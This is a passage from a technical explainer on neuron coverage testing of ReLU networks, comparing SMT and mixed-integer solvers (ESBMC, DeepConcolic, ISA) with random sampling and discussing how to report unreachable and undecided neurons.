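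Some neurons fail this test even though rounding can't activate them. For example, neuron 2 of the six-neuron toy network has pre-activation −2x₂, which reaches exactly zero and so leaves no margin. But a computer never rounds −2x₂ up to a positive number when x₂ is zero or more.

### Checking the deployed arithmetic directly

The tester can also encode the rounded arithmetic itself. Sena and colleagues did this in 2020 with ESBMC, a program that translates software into formulas for an SMT solver. Their coverage experiment used the tiny network from their rounding example, whose output is max(0, 2x − 3y) + max(0, x + 4y).

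They didn't test whether single neurons activate. Their four conditions compare the network's behavior on two inputs, and ESBMC had to find inputs that would raise coverage to at least 50%:

| Condition | Change in the hidden layer | Change in the next neuron | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-Cover | exactly one neuron changes sign | changes sign | SAFE | 0.67 s |
| DS-Cover | values shift, no sign changes | changes sign | SAFE | 26.0 s |
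| SV-Cover | exactly one neuron changes sign | value changes, sign doesn't | UNSAFE | 0.61 s |
| DV-Cover | values shift, no sign changes | value changes, sign doesn't | SAFE | 27.5 s |

"SAFE" means that no such inputs exist, so it corresponds to "unsatisfiable". "UNSAFE" means that ESBMC found a solution.

Three of the verdicts are easy to check by hand. The output is a sum of two ReLUs, so it is never negative. Since Sena and colleagues count zero as positive, its sign can't change, which rules out SS-Cover and DS-Cover. For SV-Cover, they give the inputs (2, 2) and (4, 1.3125). Between them, the first hidden neuron's pre-activation rises from −2 to about 4.1, the second stays positive and the output rises from 10 to about 13.3. The DV-Cover verdict is harder to interpret because they don't give the range of inputs that ESBMC searched.

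A proof that a neuron is unreachable sets an upper limit of zero on its value. Another experiment tested ten upper limits on the output neurons of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 24 neurons. Neurify, a verifier that doesn't model fixed-point rounding, found no violations. ESBMC modeled the network with each number stored as 16 binary digits before the point and 16 after it, and found violations of four limits.

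This kind of exact checking is still difficult. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers, including ESBMC, on 912 small programs containing activation functions, layers or whole networks, giving each verifier 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. For most networks, a real-number query with a safety margin is more practical.

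### Incomplete searches

A query that fixes the earlier neurons in the states they have on an existing test covers only one activation pattern, so an "unsatisfiable" answer doesn't rule out activating the chosen neuron under a different pattern. In the six-neuron network, neuron 6 can't activate while neuron 3 is inactive, but the input (0, 1) activates both.

To prove that a neuron is unreachable, the tester has to let the earlier neurons take either state and solve again. The tester can skip this step if the unsatisfiable core contains none of the fixed states, because the contradiction then doesn't depend on them and the answer already holds for every activation pattern.

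A solver that runs out of time hasn't proved anything either. *MUC-G4* marks such cases "UNK", for unknown, and keeps them separate from "UNSAT". Reusing cores settled about 34% of the ACAS Xu cases that its basic solver had left unknown, so the label often reflects the limits of the solver, not the network. VNN-COMP makes the same distinction in its scoring, where a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout, crash or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

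A script makes this error if it marks a neuron as unreachable whenever the solver returns anything other than "satisfiable", because it then counts every timeout and crash as proof. The script should record "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" and "unknown" separately, along with the time limit.

### Deleting the neuron or changing the constraints

If a neuron is unreachable at a threshold of zero, its output is zero on every valid input, so the tester can delete it. Serra and colleagues prove that deleting such neurons leaves the network's output unchanged on those inputs, and they call the original and reduced networks "local equivalent".

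The proof is local, meaning it covers only inputs in the permitted range. Neuron b activates at (1.1, 0), which is outside that range, so deleting it could change the output there. Deletion is safe only if the deployed system rejects inputs outside the range and the threshold is zero. At a threshold of 0.2, neuron a₁ is unreachable, but it can still output up to 0.1, so deleting it could change the result.

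Sometimes the better response to an unsatisfiable answer is to change the constraints. If the constraints describe physical limits, such as a pixel's brightness range, the tester can accept the proof. If the tester chose them for convenience, for example to stay close to one image, the neuron may still activate on valid inputs that they exclude. The unsatisfiable core then shows which constraints to reconsider first.

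### Adjusting the coverage figure

Chip designers face a similar decision. They simulate a design and record which lines and branches of its code have run. They can then use formal tools to search for a sequence of inputs that reaches each remaining line or branch. If a tool proves that one is unreachable, engineers can exclude it from the coverage total. As with neural networks, overly strict assumptions about the inputs can make reachable code look unreachable.

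Unlike a fully connected network, a chip has memory, so its behavior depends on earlier inputs. A tool may show only that an item is unreachable within, say, 50 clock cycles, and a longer sequence might still reach it. For the network, one complete query determines whether an item is reachable. However, a chip's logic works with bits, which formulas can represent exactly, so chip analysis has no gap between real numbers and rounded ones. An unreachable line in a chip design may also point to a design error, because someone wrote that line for a purpose. Neurons are not assigned purposes, and training can leave one inactive without anything having gone wrong.

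Suppose a network has 100 hidden neurons. Tests cover 90, the solver proves 6 unreachable, and 4 remain undecided. There are three ways to report the coverage:

| Treatment of uncovered neurons | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Count all ten as uncovered | 90/100 | 90% |
| Exclude the 6 unreachable neurons and count the 4 undecided ones as uncovered | 90/94 | 95.7% |
| Exclude all ten | 90/90 | 100% |

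The first figure needs no solver and is easy to compare with other studies, but this network can't score above 94% on it. The second gives the share of neurons covered among those that might be reachable. It is a safe lower limit, because proving any of the undecided neurons unreachable would raise it. The third is correct only if all four undecided neurons are unreachable. Until that is settled, the tester can say that coverage of the reachable neurons is between 95.7% and 100%. Readers can work out all of these figures if the tester reports the three counts, along with the threshold, the input constraints and the solver's time limit.

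Excluding undecided neurons by default would also reward a weaker search. A tester who gave the solver no time would have ten undecided neurons, exclude them all and report 100% coverage.

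## How random sampling compares

Random sampling checks every neuron each time it runs the network, and it works on networks of any size. It can't prove that a neuron is unreachable, so the comparison with solvers is mainly about how many reachable neurons it finds and how long it takes.

### The probability of activating a neuron

Suppose a random input activates a neuron with probability p. It misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them activates the neuron is therefore

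1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the two-input example network, neuron a₁ activates when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.9. These inputs form a triangle in one corner of the permitted square, with two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.005, so an input drawn uniformly from the square activates a₁ with probability 0.005. Neuron a₂ activates when x₁ is larger than x₂, which happens with probability 0.5, and neuron b never activates.

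| Neuron | p | Found after 10 samples | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.005 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| b | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The expected neuron coverage, the average of the three probabilities, is 46% after 100 samples and 66% after 1,000. It can't rise above 67% because b is unreachable.

If every sample misses, the same formula gives an upper limit on p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n. After 1,000 misses on neuron b, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.003, because a neuron with a higher p would produce 1,000 straight misses less than 5% of the time. A million misses lower the limit to 3 in a million, but no number of samples can lower it to zero. If ten neurons never activate during sampling, each limit has to be 5.3/n for the tester to be 95% confident in all ten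 together.

Coverage that has stopped rising is weak evidence that the remaining neurons are unreachable. Suppose 90 of a network's 100 neurons each respond to one input in ten, and the other ten each respond to one in a million. The first 100 samples will almost certainly cover all 90 common neurons. The next 9,900 have about a 9% chance of activating even one of the other ten. Coverage would probably stay at 90% for thousands of samples, even though every neuron is reachable.

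### Noise in high dimensions

Neuron a₁ is hard to activate by random sampling because both of its inputs must be close to 1. With more inputs, a condition like this is much less likely to be met by chance. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs between 0 and 1 and activates only if their sum exceeds 9.9. Setting all ten inputs to 1 activates it, but the probability that a random input does so is 0.1¹⁰/10!, or about 3 in 100 quadrillion. At a million draws per second, random sampling would take more than 1,000 years on average to find such an input.

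A neuron can be rare under noise even if its condition is much less extreme. Suppose it takes a 784-pixel image as input, with a weight of 0.05 on half the pixels, −0.05 on the other half, and a bias of −2. The input is uniform noise, meaning that each pixel is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The probability that the neuron activates follows from the average and spread of its pre-activation:

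1. Each pixel averages 0.5, so the positive and negative weights cancel on average. The average pre-activation is therefore the bias, −2.
2. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The variance of the pre-activation is 784 × 0.05²/12, or about 0.163, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.404.
3. To activate the neuron, the noise must push the pre-activation more than 2 above its average, or about 4.95 standard deviations. If the sum follows a normal distribution, this happens about 4 times in 10 million.

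Random sampling would need 2.7 million noise images on average to activate this neuron. But the neuron's pre-activation reaches its maximum of 17.6 when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every other pixel is 0.

Noise rarely activates the neuron because the effects of hundreds of independent pixels mostly cancel out. If the neuron had only eight inputs, with weights of ±4.9 and the same bias, its maximum would still be 17.6, but noise would activate it about 31% of the time.

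Real images have structure that noise lacks. Suppose the positive weights cover the left half of the image and the negative weights cover the right half. The neuron then activates whenever the average brightness of the left half exceeds that of the right by more than 0.102. In noise, both halves average close to 0.5 and typically differ by about 0.02. In a photograph lit from the left, the difference could easily exceed 0.102. Even if each half is simply filled with a single random brightness, the neuron activates about 40% of the time.

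How often the neuron activates also depends on the type of noise. If each pixel is randomly black or white, instead of any shade from black to white, the neuron activates about once in 500 images, roughly 5,000 times as often. Both kinds of noise satisfy the same input constraints, so a tester who reports a result for "random inputs" should say how the inputs were drawn.

Guided search avoids the problem. It can start from a typical noise image, brighten every pixel whose weight is positive, and darken the others. Changing each pixel by slightly more than 0.05 is enough to activate the neuron.

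Deeper layers can have the same problem. If nearly every noise image activates the same neurons in the first layer, the second layer receives similar values each time, and a million noise images may test that layer little better than a handful would.

Noise can also activate neurons that real images don't. A neuron with a weight of 0.05 on all 784 pixels and a bias of −15 has an average pre-activation of 4.6 on noise, so it is active on almost every noise image. On a mostly black image with an average brightness of 0.13, its pre-activation is about −9.9, so it is inactive. High coverage from noise therefore doesn't guarantee high coverage from realistic images.

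### Real and altered images

In many experiments, "random" means picked at random from a test set. These images are realistic and usually come with correct labels, but their number is limited. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. If none of them activates a neuron, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.0003 on p. This limit applies to digits collected in the same way, and the tester can't lower it without collecting more images.

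Coverage also depends on the mix of images, so a sample of MNIST images that happens to contain mostly one digit will cover fewer neurons than a balanced sample of the same size. Pei and colleagues compared 200 pairs of MNIST images on a network with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 of these in common, while two images of different digits shared only about 46. A same-digit pair therefore covered about 94 neurons, and a different-digit pair about 121.

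A tester can generate unlimited inputs by randomly altering real images, such as by rotating them, blurring them or changing their brightness. But these inputs are not independent draws from the full range of valid images. A thousand versions of one handwritten 7 may all fail to activate a neuron that nearly any handwritten 1 would activate. The 3/n limit then applies only to alterations of that 7. Strong alterations can also produce images that nobody could label.

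### Coverage from real images

Most of the published measurements are several years old and concern small image classifiers. LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are digit classifiers with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image. The table shows how much of each network the full MNIST test set covered. The first two columns of results come from *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022). The last comes from Pei and colleagues' 2017 experiments, which used separately trained networks and the rescaled outputs described earlier.

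| Network | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.75, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 61.9% | 57.7% |
| LeNet-4 | 90.6% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 96.1% | 85.7% | 83.6% |

Raising the threshold lowers p for every neuron. In the two-input example, a threshold of 0.05 shrinks the triangle for a₁ to a quarter of its area, and a threshold of 0.2 eliminates it. For LeNet-1, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.2 reduces coverage from full to less than two-thirds on the same images.

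The 2022 paper also includes TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Its 7,386 test images covered only 67.65% of the neurons at either threshold, and the rest never rose above zero. The network is probably small enough for a solver to determine whether many of those neurons can be activated.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) states that a few training images can achieve 100% neuron coverage. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes an experiment in which Sun, Huang and colleagues covered close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons with 25 random MNIST test images.

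This result would require almost every neuron in the classifier to respond to a substantial share of digits. For 25 images to activate a neuron with 95% probability, the neuron has to respond to at least 11% of digits. If it responds to only 1%, the probability falls to 22%. Some networks may meet this requirement, but the LeNet-4 in the table does not. All 10,000 test images together covered 90.6% of its neurons, so no 25 of them could cover more.

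*Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) gives a different account of the 25-image experiment. It says the researchers drew a value between 0 and 0.1 for any neuron that an image left inactive. If so, the images themselves may not have activated all the neurons, and the result is poor evidence that 25 images are enough.

Pei and colleagues measured much lower coverage with ten random test images, but they counted a neuron as covered only if its rescaled output exceeded 0.75. The images covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers, and at most 1.5% in three much larger networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The high threshold probably explains much of the gap between these results and the 25-image claim.

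### Guided search against random selection

Pei and colleagues also compared their tool, DeepXplore, with random selection. They gave each method the same number of inputs, equal to 1% of the test set (100 images for MNIST). DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons on average.

The comparison used equal numbers of inputs, not equal time. DeepXplore repeatedly runs the network and calculates gradients to produce one input, while picking an image from a test set takes almost no computation. DeepXplore could also change the lighting in its images, whereas the randomly selected images were unchanged. Randomly changing their lighting might have closed part of the gap.

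Another experiment by Pei and colleagues suggests that targeting inactive neurons added little to DeepXplore's coverage. DeepXplore normally searches for images that several networks classify differently and that activate new neurons. In three runs with 2,000 starting digits and a threshold of 0.25, they turned off the search for new neurons. Coverage was 66.7% to 69.4% without it and 67.8% to 70.6% with it, a gain of just over one percentage point in each run. The gain might have been larger with fewer starting images, since 2,000 digits already activate most of the neurons that are easy to activate.

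In the timing experiment mentioned earlier, DeepXplore started from nine images and reached 100% coverage of the MNIST networks in about seven seconds. The experiment excluded the fully connected layers of the MNIST, ImageNet and self-driving networks because they had neurons that were very hard to activate.

Ruan and colleagues compared three guided tools in 2018, using a threshold of zero. Their own tool, L0-TRE, searches for an input that activates a chosen neuron while changing as few pixels as possible in an existing test. It tries a grid of values for each pixel, ranks the pixels by their effect and combines the most effective changes. DeepConcolic, discussed earlier, uses an optimizer instead. CIFAR-10 is a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

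| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L0-TRE | 98.95% | 98.63% |
| DeepConcolic | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepXplore (three types of image change) | 80.77–82.68% | 77.56–83.25% |

The results are averages over at least ten runs. They don't include a random baseline, so they can't be used to tell how much any of the tools gained over sampling. The tools also changed images differently. L0-TRE could give a few pixels any permitted value, while DeepXplore adjusted the lighting or covered parts of the image.

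Small differences between the tools may not mean much either. Huang's slide deck *Testing Deep Neural Networks* lists DeepConcolic's neuron coverage on CIFAR-10 as 89.59% when it limits the largest change to any pixel, and 99.69% when it limits the number of changed pixels. The second figure is higher than L0-TRE's. The slides also call neuron coverage "too easy to reach 100%", although they list no result that high for these tools.

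In *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) compared their tool, Adapt, with earlier tools and with a method they call "Random". All the methods had the same average limit on how far an image could change and the same time limit, which was ten minutes per starting image for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 and an hour for two larger networks. On the two LeNet networks, all the earlier tools did worse than "Random", but this does not show that random sampling beats guided search.

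However, "Random" is a guided search. It picks ten neurons at random and follows the gradient to raise their values, rather than drawing inputs at random. The result also concerns top-k neuron coverage with k = 3, which counts a neuron as covered if its value is among the three highest in its layer on some input. On ordinary neuron coverage, with a threshold of 0.5 for the small networks, the best earlier tool was DeepXplore for LeNet-4 and a version of DLFuzz, another gradient tool, for LeNet-5. Adapt came first in every setting. The experiment therefore shows that a poor rule for choosing target neurons can be worse than choosing them at random.

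TensorFuzz, which alters images at random and keeps those that increase coverage, was the closest method to random sampling in that study. In the same amount of time, it made about twice as many alterations to the LeNet-4 images as the gradient-based tools, but generally raised coverage less. This is better evidence for guided search than DeepXplore's result because the time limits were equal.

Adapt learns which neurons to target as it runs. On VGG-19, one of the two larger networks, it learned to avoid neurons in the last quarter of the layers, which includes the fully connected ones. This fits Pei and colleagues' experience that such neurons are hard to activate.

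More recently, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, tested networks that convert camera images into electrical stimulation for visual implants. They compared fully random images, randomly altered images, and alterations guided by either several kinds of neuron coverage or the network's outputs. To equalize running times, they set the number of tests for each strategy according to how long one test took. They counted unsafe outputs, such as too much total current, and measured how varied these were. Guidance based on the network's outputs did better than both the random strategies and neuron coverage. The study doesn't rank the strategies by neurons covered, so its results don't update the older ones on coverage. Ben Braiek and Khomh also describe experiments in which random testing did worse than guided tools, but those too counted errors instead of neurons.

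### Conditions for a fair comparison

None of these experiments compares random sampling with a complete solver on the same neurons. Such a comparison should give both methods the same total computing time. Sun and colleagues (2018) took 0.5 to 0.9 seconds on a laptop to solve one linear program, covering a single activation pattern, for fully connected digit classifiers with 182 to 378 hidden neurons. Processing an image with one of these networks, which has 260 hidden neurons, takes about 74,000 multiplications. A laptop can do billions of multiplications per second, so it could plausibly run the network on 50,000 images per second and check all 260 neurons each time.

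If a solver spends 20 seconds on each of ten silent neurons, sampling at that rate can test 10 million images in the same 200 seconds. Those images would have about a 98% chance of activating a neuron that activates as rarely as the one in the 784-pixel example. Comparing one solver query with 100 random images would make sampling look much weaker than it is. The solver's total time should include queries that end in "unknown" and any time spent calculating bounds.

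Both methods also need the same input constraints. Suppose every test input for the two-input network has x₁ + x₂ below 1.5. Sampling from these inputs will never activate a₁, while a solver that may use the whole square will find (1, 1). The solver succeeds because it has more inputs available, which doesn't show that it searches better. The tester could let the sampler use the whole square, or restrict the solver to sums below 1.5, and the solver would then prove a₁ unreachable. For images, where no simple formula separates realistic inputs from noise, it helps to report results for noise and real images separately.

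The comparison should count neurons proved unreachable separately from those covered. Suppose a network has 100 hidden neurons. Sampling covers 90. A solver working on its own finds inputs for 93, proves 5 unreachable and leaves 2 undecided. These results can produce very different percentages:

| Neurons in the total | Sampling | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 for both methods | 90% | 93% |
| The 95 not proved unreachable, for both methods | 94.7% | 97.9% |
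| 100 for sampling, 95 for the solver | 90% | 97.9% |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it counts neurons that no valid input can activate as misses for sampling. The first two rows are fair, but neither includes the solver's five proofs.

Coverage measured by random sampling also varies from run to run. With 100 samples, about four in ten runs would find a₁ and give 67% coverage of the example network, while the rest would miss it and give 33%.

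## Covering a whole network with sampling and a solver together

To find out which neurons in a network can be activated, a tester can start by sampling inputs, which quickly covers the neurons that many inputs activate. The tester can then use the solver only on the neurons that no sample activated.

### The procedure

1. Fix the threshold and the input constraints, because every later answer depends on them.
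2. Run the network on all available test inputs that meet the constraints, then on random ones. For each neuron, record whether it ever activated and which input gave it its highest pre-activation.
3. List the neurons that never activated.
4. Calculate bounds for the listed neurons. Any neuron with an upper limit of zero or less is unreachable.
5. Query the solver about the neurons still on the list, starting with the layer nearest the input. Give each query a time limit.
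6. Run each witness through the real network, add it to the test set and strike off every neuron it activates, including neurons the query wasn't about.
7. Report which neurons are covered, which are unreachable and which remain undecided.

Suppose the only test for the six-neuron toy network is (1, 0), which leaves neurons 2, 3 and 6 silent. The upper limit for neuron 2 is zero, so it is unreachable. Neuron 3 has pre-activation x₂ − x₁, which reaches its maximum of 1 at (0, 1). Running the network on (0, 1) activates both neuron 3 and neuron 6. The tester has now classified all six neurons, five as covered and one as unreachable, without calling the solver.

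The choice of witness can affect how many queries are needed. The input (0.4, 0.5) also activates neuron 3, but it gives neuron 6 a pre-activation of −1.2, so neuron 6 would have needed its own query. A witness that activates the target strongly may cover more of the later neurons than one that barely activates it.

Starting near the input helps because queries about early layers contain fewer ReLUs and are usually easier. Their answers also simplify later queries, since an unreachable neuron is always zero and drops out of the formulas for the next layer. In their 2020 work on deleting neurons, Serra and colleagues point out that working from the first layer to the last also gives the tightest possible limits for a mixed-integer encoding, provided the solver finds each neuron's exact minimum and maximum.

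Witnesses are also good starting points for more sampling. In the two-input example network, only one in 200 random inputs activates neuron a₁, but practically every valid input within 0.05 of the witness (1, 1) does. If a deeper neuron can activate only when a₁ is active, samples near the witness are far more likely to activate it than samples from the whole square.

The tester can begin with a short time limit, such as ten seconds per query, and return to the undecided neurons later. By then, an input found for another neuron may have activated some of them.

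### DeepConcolic

The word "concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". A concolic tool runs a program on a concrete input, describes part of that run in formulas, and solves them to get a new input. In 2018, Sun and colleagues applied this to neural networks in their tool DeepConcolic, which can start from a single image.

DeepConcolic first targets the neuron not yet activated that came closest to activating on any existing test, and starts from that test. Comparing raw values across layers can be misleading because their scales differ. If the lowest values are around −10 in one layer and −100 in the next, a value of −2 in the second layer is relatively closer to zero than −1 in the first. DeepConcolic therefore multiplies each layer's values by a factor, estimated from a large sample of inputs, that brings the layers to a similar scale.

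Next, it builds the linear program described earlier, which keeps the neurons in earlier layers in the same state as on the chosen test. Among the inputs that meet this constraint and activate the target, the program finds the one closest to the chosen test, measured by the largest change to any pixel.

In the six-neuron network, the input found for one neuron can serve as the starting point for the next. On the test (1, 0), neuron 3 has a pre-activation of −1 and neuron 6 has −4. If we ignore the scaling factors and leave out neuron 2, DeepConcolic targets neuron 3 first. The closest input that activates it is about (0.499, 0.501), where neuron 6 is still inactive at about −2.5. Starting from this new test, with neuron 3 now active, a second linear program finds an input near (0.38, 0.62) that activates neuron 6.

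DeepConcolic would have failed if it had tried neuron 6 first, starting from (1, 0), because neuron 6 can't activate while neuron 3 is inactive. The order of targets therefore affects the result, and it makes sense to retry failed neurons whenever the test set grows.

Finally, DeepConcolic checks that the new input lies within a set distance of an image whose correct label is known, which gives the new input an expected label. If the check fails, the tool looks for another test and target. Once it has used up its budget for a neuron, it records that neuron as failed. A failed neuron belongs on the undecided list because the search tried only some activation patterns and the distance check may have rejected a genuine witness.

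Sun and colleagues also tried a search that limits the number of changed pixels. This distance doesn't fit into a linear program, so they used a different optimization method. With a limit of 12 hours on a 24-core machine, the two searches reached this average coverage:

| Search method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small color photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, limiting the largest change to any pixel | 97.60% | 84.98% |
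| Global optimization, limiting the number of changed pixels | 95.91% | 98.63% |

On the photographs, the second method covered almost 14 percentage points more than linear programming, so linear programming missed many neurons that some image can activate. On the digits, the second method missed some neurons that linear programming found. Running both would probably have covered more than either alone. DeepXplore finished in seconds but had lower coverage in the earlier comparison.

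Neither method proved any neuron unreachable. We therefore can't tell how much of the remaining 1% to 15% was possible to cover.

The paper compares against random inputs only for a different quantity, the ratio of the change in a network's output to the change in its input. For one digit, a million random pairs of nearby images produced ratios of at most 3.23, while a directed search reached 10.38. The directed search didn't use linear programming or an SMT solver, but its result shows that random sampling can fall far short of an extreme value.

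### One optimization problem for all neurons

DeepConcolic handles neurons one at a time and can't prove that a deep neuron is unreachable. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) present ISA ("Identifying Stable Activations"), an algorithm that handles the whole network at once and can prove that neurons are unreachable. ISA is designed to find all the stable neurons, both always active and always inactive, so that a developer can shrink the network.

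ISA first runs the training images through the network and lists the neurons that no image activated and those that every image activated. It then looks for a valid input that switches as many of these neurons as possible to the opposite state.

The mixed-integer encoding already has an on/off variable δᵢ for each neuron. ISA adds a variable pᵢ for every neuron not yet seen active and a variable qᵢ for every neuron not yet seen inactive. All of them lie between 0 and 1, and the problem is to

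maximize the sum of all pᵢ and qᵢ

subject to pᵢ ≤ δᵢ and qᵢ ≤ 1 − δᵢ

together with the usual constraints for the network and its inputs. A pᵢ can be 1 only if neuron i is on, and a qᵢ can be 1 only if neuron i is off. The maximum is therefore the largest number of new states that a single input can produce. After finding an input, ISA removes the states it has now seen and continues. If the maximum is zero, no valid input can produce any of the missing states. Every neuron still on the first list is then unreachable, and every neuron still on the second is always active.

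In the two-input example network, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) make every neuron inactive at least once and activate every neuron except a₁ and b. ISA maximizes p₁ + p_b and gets 1, for instance at (1, 1), where a₁ activates. It then drops p₁ and maximizes p_b alone, which gives zero, so b is unreachable.

A network with N hidden neurons needs at most N + 1 such rounds, because each round except the last removes at least one missing state. In practice, ISA needs only one run of the solver. Whenever the solver finds a solution, a small piece of added code reads off the new states and makes the solver stop counting them.

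ISA also combines running the network with solving. The solver repeatedly solves an easier version of the problem in which the on/off variables may take fractional values. Each solution contains a valid input, although the solution as a whole doesn't describe a real run of the network. ISA runs the network on that input and records the states it produces. Serra and colleagues found that this worked better than trying random inputs.

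For coverage, a tester can leave out the q variables, since only the neurons never seen active matter. Because the encoding leaves δᵢ free when a pre-activation is exactly zero, ISA could also count neuron 2 of the six-neuron network as active on the input (1, 0). The tester can prevent this by requiring a pre-activation of at least a small positive number, such as 0.001, whenever pᵢ is 1. A maximum of zero then proves that none of the remaining neurons can reach 0.001.

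### Speed and time limits

Serra and colleagues compared ISA with their own 2020 method, which solves separate problems for each neuron. ISA was faster by a median factor of 183 on CIFAR-10 classifiers, 137 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and a little over 80 on MNIST. The speedup grew with network size, from 77 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons to 193 for two layers of 400.

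Part of this gain comes from using the training images first. Without that step, ISA took about three times as long on the MNIST networks with two layers of 100 neurons. This supports running inputs that take little compute to test before calling a solver.

Serra and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and stopped any run that took more than three hours. These are some of their results for MNIST:

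| Hidden layers | L1 penalty | Accuracy | Average time | Neurons removed | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | none | 97.92% | 3.4 s | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| 2 × 100 | 0.0002 | 97.91% | 3.5 s | 18% | 0 of 5 |
| 2 × 800 | none | 98.21% | 38 s | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| 2 × 800 | 0.000075 | 98.23% | 22 min | 12% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 × 100 | none | 98.06% | 33 min | 0% | 1 of 5 |
| 5 × 100 | 0.000175 | 98.1% | 67 min | 15% | 3 of 5 |

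The averages leave out the runs that hit the limit, so the true times for the deepest networks are longer. Depth increased the running time more than width did. Networks with 500 hidden neurons in five layers of 100 often took more than half an hour, while unpenalized networks with 1,600 neurons in two layers took less than a minute.

If ISA runs out of time, one difficult neuron can leave all the other remaining neurons undecided, because ISA proves nothing about any of them until it has shown that the maximum is zero. With separate queries, only the neurons whose own queries time out remain undecided. The inputs ISA has already found are still valid tests, so a tester can run it first and, if it doesn't finish, send the remaining neurons to the solver one by one. Each separate query can also leave out all the layers after its target neuron, which ISA has to include to cover the whole network.

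### How many neurons are unreachable

The second column of the table refers to L1 regularization, which adds a penalty to the training objective proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This pushes weights toward zero, which limits how much the inputs can change a neuron's pre-activation. If all 784 weights of a first-layer neuron are 0.001 and its bias is −1, even an all-white image raises its pre-activation only to −0.216, so the neuron is unreachable.

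Without the penalty, Serra and colleagues could remove almost no neurons. Their method deletes every unreachable neuron, so in networks where it removed none, every hidden neuron is reachable. Some test set therefore covers them all, though some of its images may look like noise.

With the penalty, they could remove around 20% of the neurons from the larger MNIST networks without losing accuracy. Some of these neurons were reachable, because the method also merges always-active neurons whose outputs duplicate a combination of others. At most 20% of the neurons are therefore unreachable, so the maximum possible coverage is at least 80%. A tester who stops at 85% may have covered every reachable neuron or missed up to 15% of the network's neurons.

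The share also depends on the details of training. For MNIST networks with two layers of 100 neurons and a penalty of 0.0001, the 2020 experiments removed about 15% of the neurons and the 2021 experiments only 3.4%. On CIFAR-10, networks of the same size lost no neurons when the penalty was 0.000025 and 31% when it was 0.00005, while accuracy hardly changed. So a tester can't estimate the number of unreachable neurons from someone else's network, even one that looks similar.

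Looking for small weights is not a reliable way to find unreachable neurons either. Serra and colleagues ranked all the connections in each network by weight size and found that some connections of unreachable neurons were among the largest 1%. These large weights have no effect because the neurons never activate.

The most extreme case was a strong penalty applied to autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. In most of these autoencoders, every hidden neuron was stable. Any single valid input then gives the highest neuron coverage the network can reach, since it activates all the always-active neurons and no valid input can activate the rest. ISA took only seconds on these networks, but their reconstruction error was up to about twice as large as without the penalty.

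### Limiting the total brightness

Serra and colleagues also repeated their MNIST analysis with the brightness constraint mentioned earlier. An image's pixel values can sum to anything from 0 to 784, but the sums for digits in the data lay between 15 and 320, so they allowed only sums in the narrower range. They limited the total rather than individual pixels because rotating or shifting a digit leaves its total brightness roughly the same.

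Among the runs that finished both with and without the constraint, 69.6% were faster with it, and the geometric mean time fell by 17.7%, a modest gain for a single extra condition.

The constraint has a larger effect on what a proof covers. Images of uniform noise have an average total of 392, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the constraint excludes practically all of them. A neuron that activates on nearly every noise image could be unreachable under the constraint. The constraint could also exclude an unusually bold digit whose total exceeds 320.

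### Relying on training data alone

For networks too large for ISA, Serra and colleagues considered skipping the solver and counting a neuron as stable if it stayed in the same state on every training image. By this standard, 31.93% of the neurons in their MNIST classifiers looked stable, as did about 41% to 42% of those in the CIFAR classifiers.

When they then ran the test images, some neurons that had looked stable changed state, which proved that they were not stable. These made up 1.16% of the apparently stable neurons in the MNIST classifiers, 0.60% in the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 1.19% in the CIFAR-100 classifiers. The figures are only lower limits on the error, because the test images are the same kind of image as the training data. A neuron that responds to one digit in 20,000 has only a 39% chance of activating on any of 10,000 test images, and the test set contains no noise or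 other unusual inputs.

A developer who wants a smaller network and can measure its accuracy afterward may accept an error rate of about 1%. In a coverage report, the same errors would label reachable neurons as unreachable and remove them from the total, so the solver should check neurons that look inactive on the training data.

### Later concolic tools

By 2021, DeepConcolic could search for inputs using linear programming, pixel-by-pixel optimization, gradients or random mutation, according to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021). The paper's example setup limits the linear programming solver to ten minutes.

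This version can also apply extra filters to each new input. These filters are useful for data such as phone motion-sensor readings, which have 561 values per recording in the tutorial's example. Unlike pixels, these values can have fixed relations to one another, so changing each one slightly can produce a recording that no phone could make.

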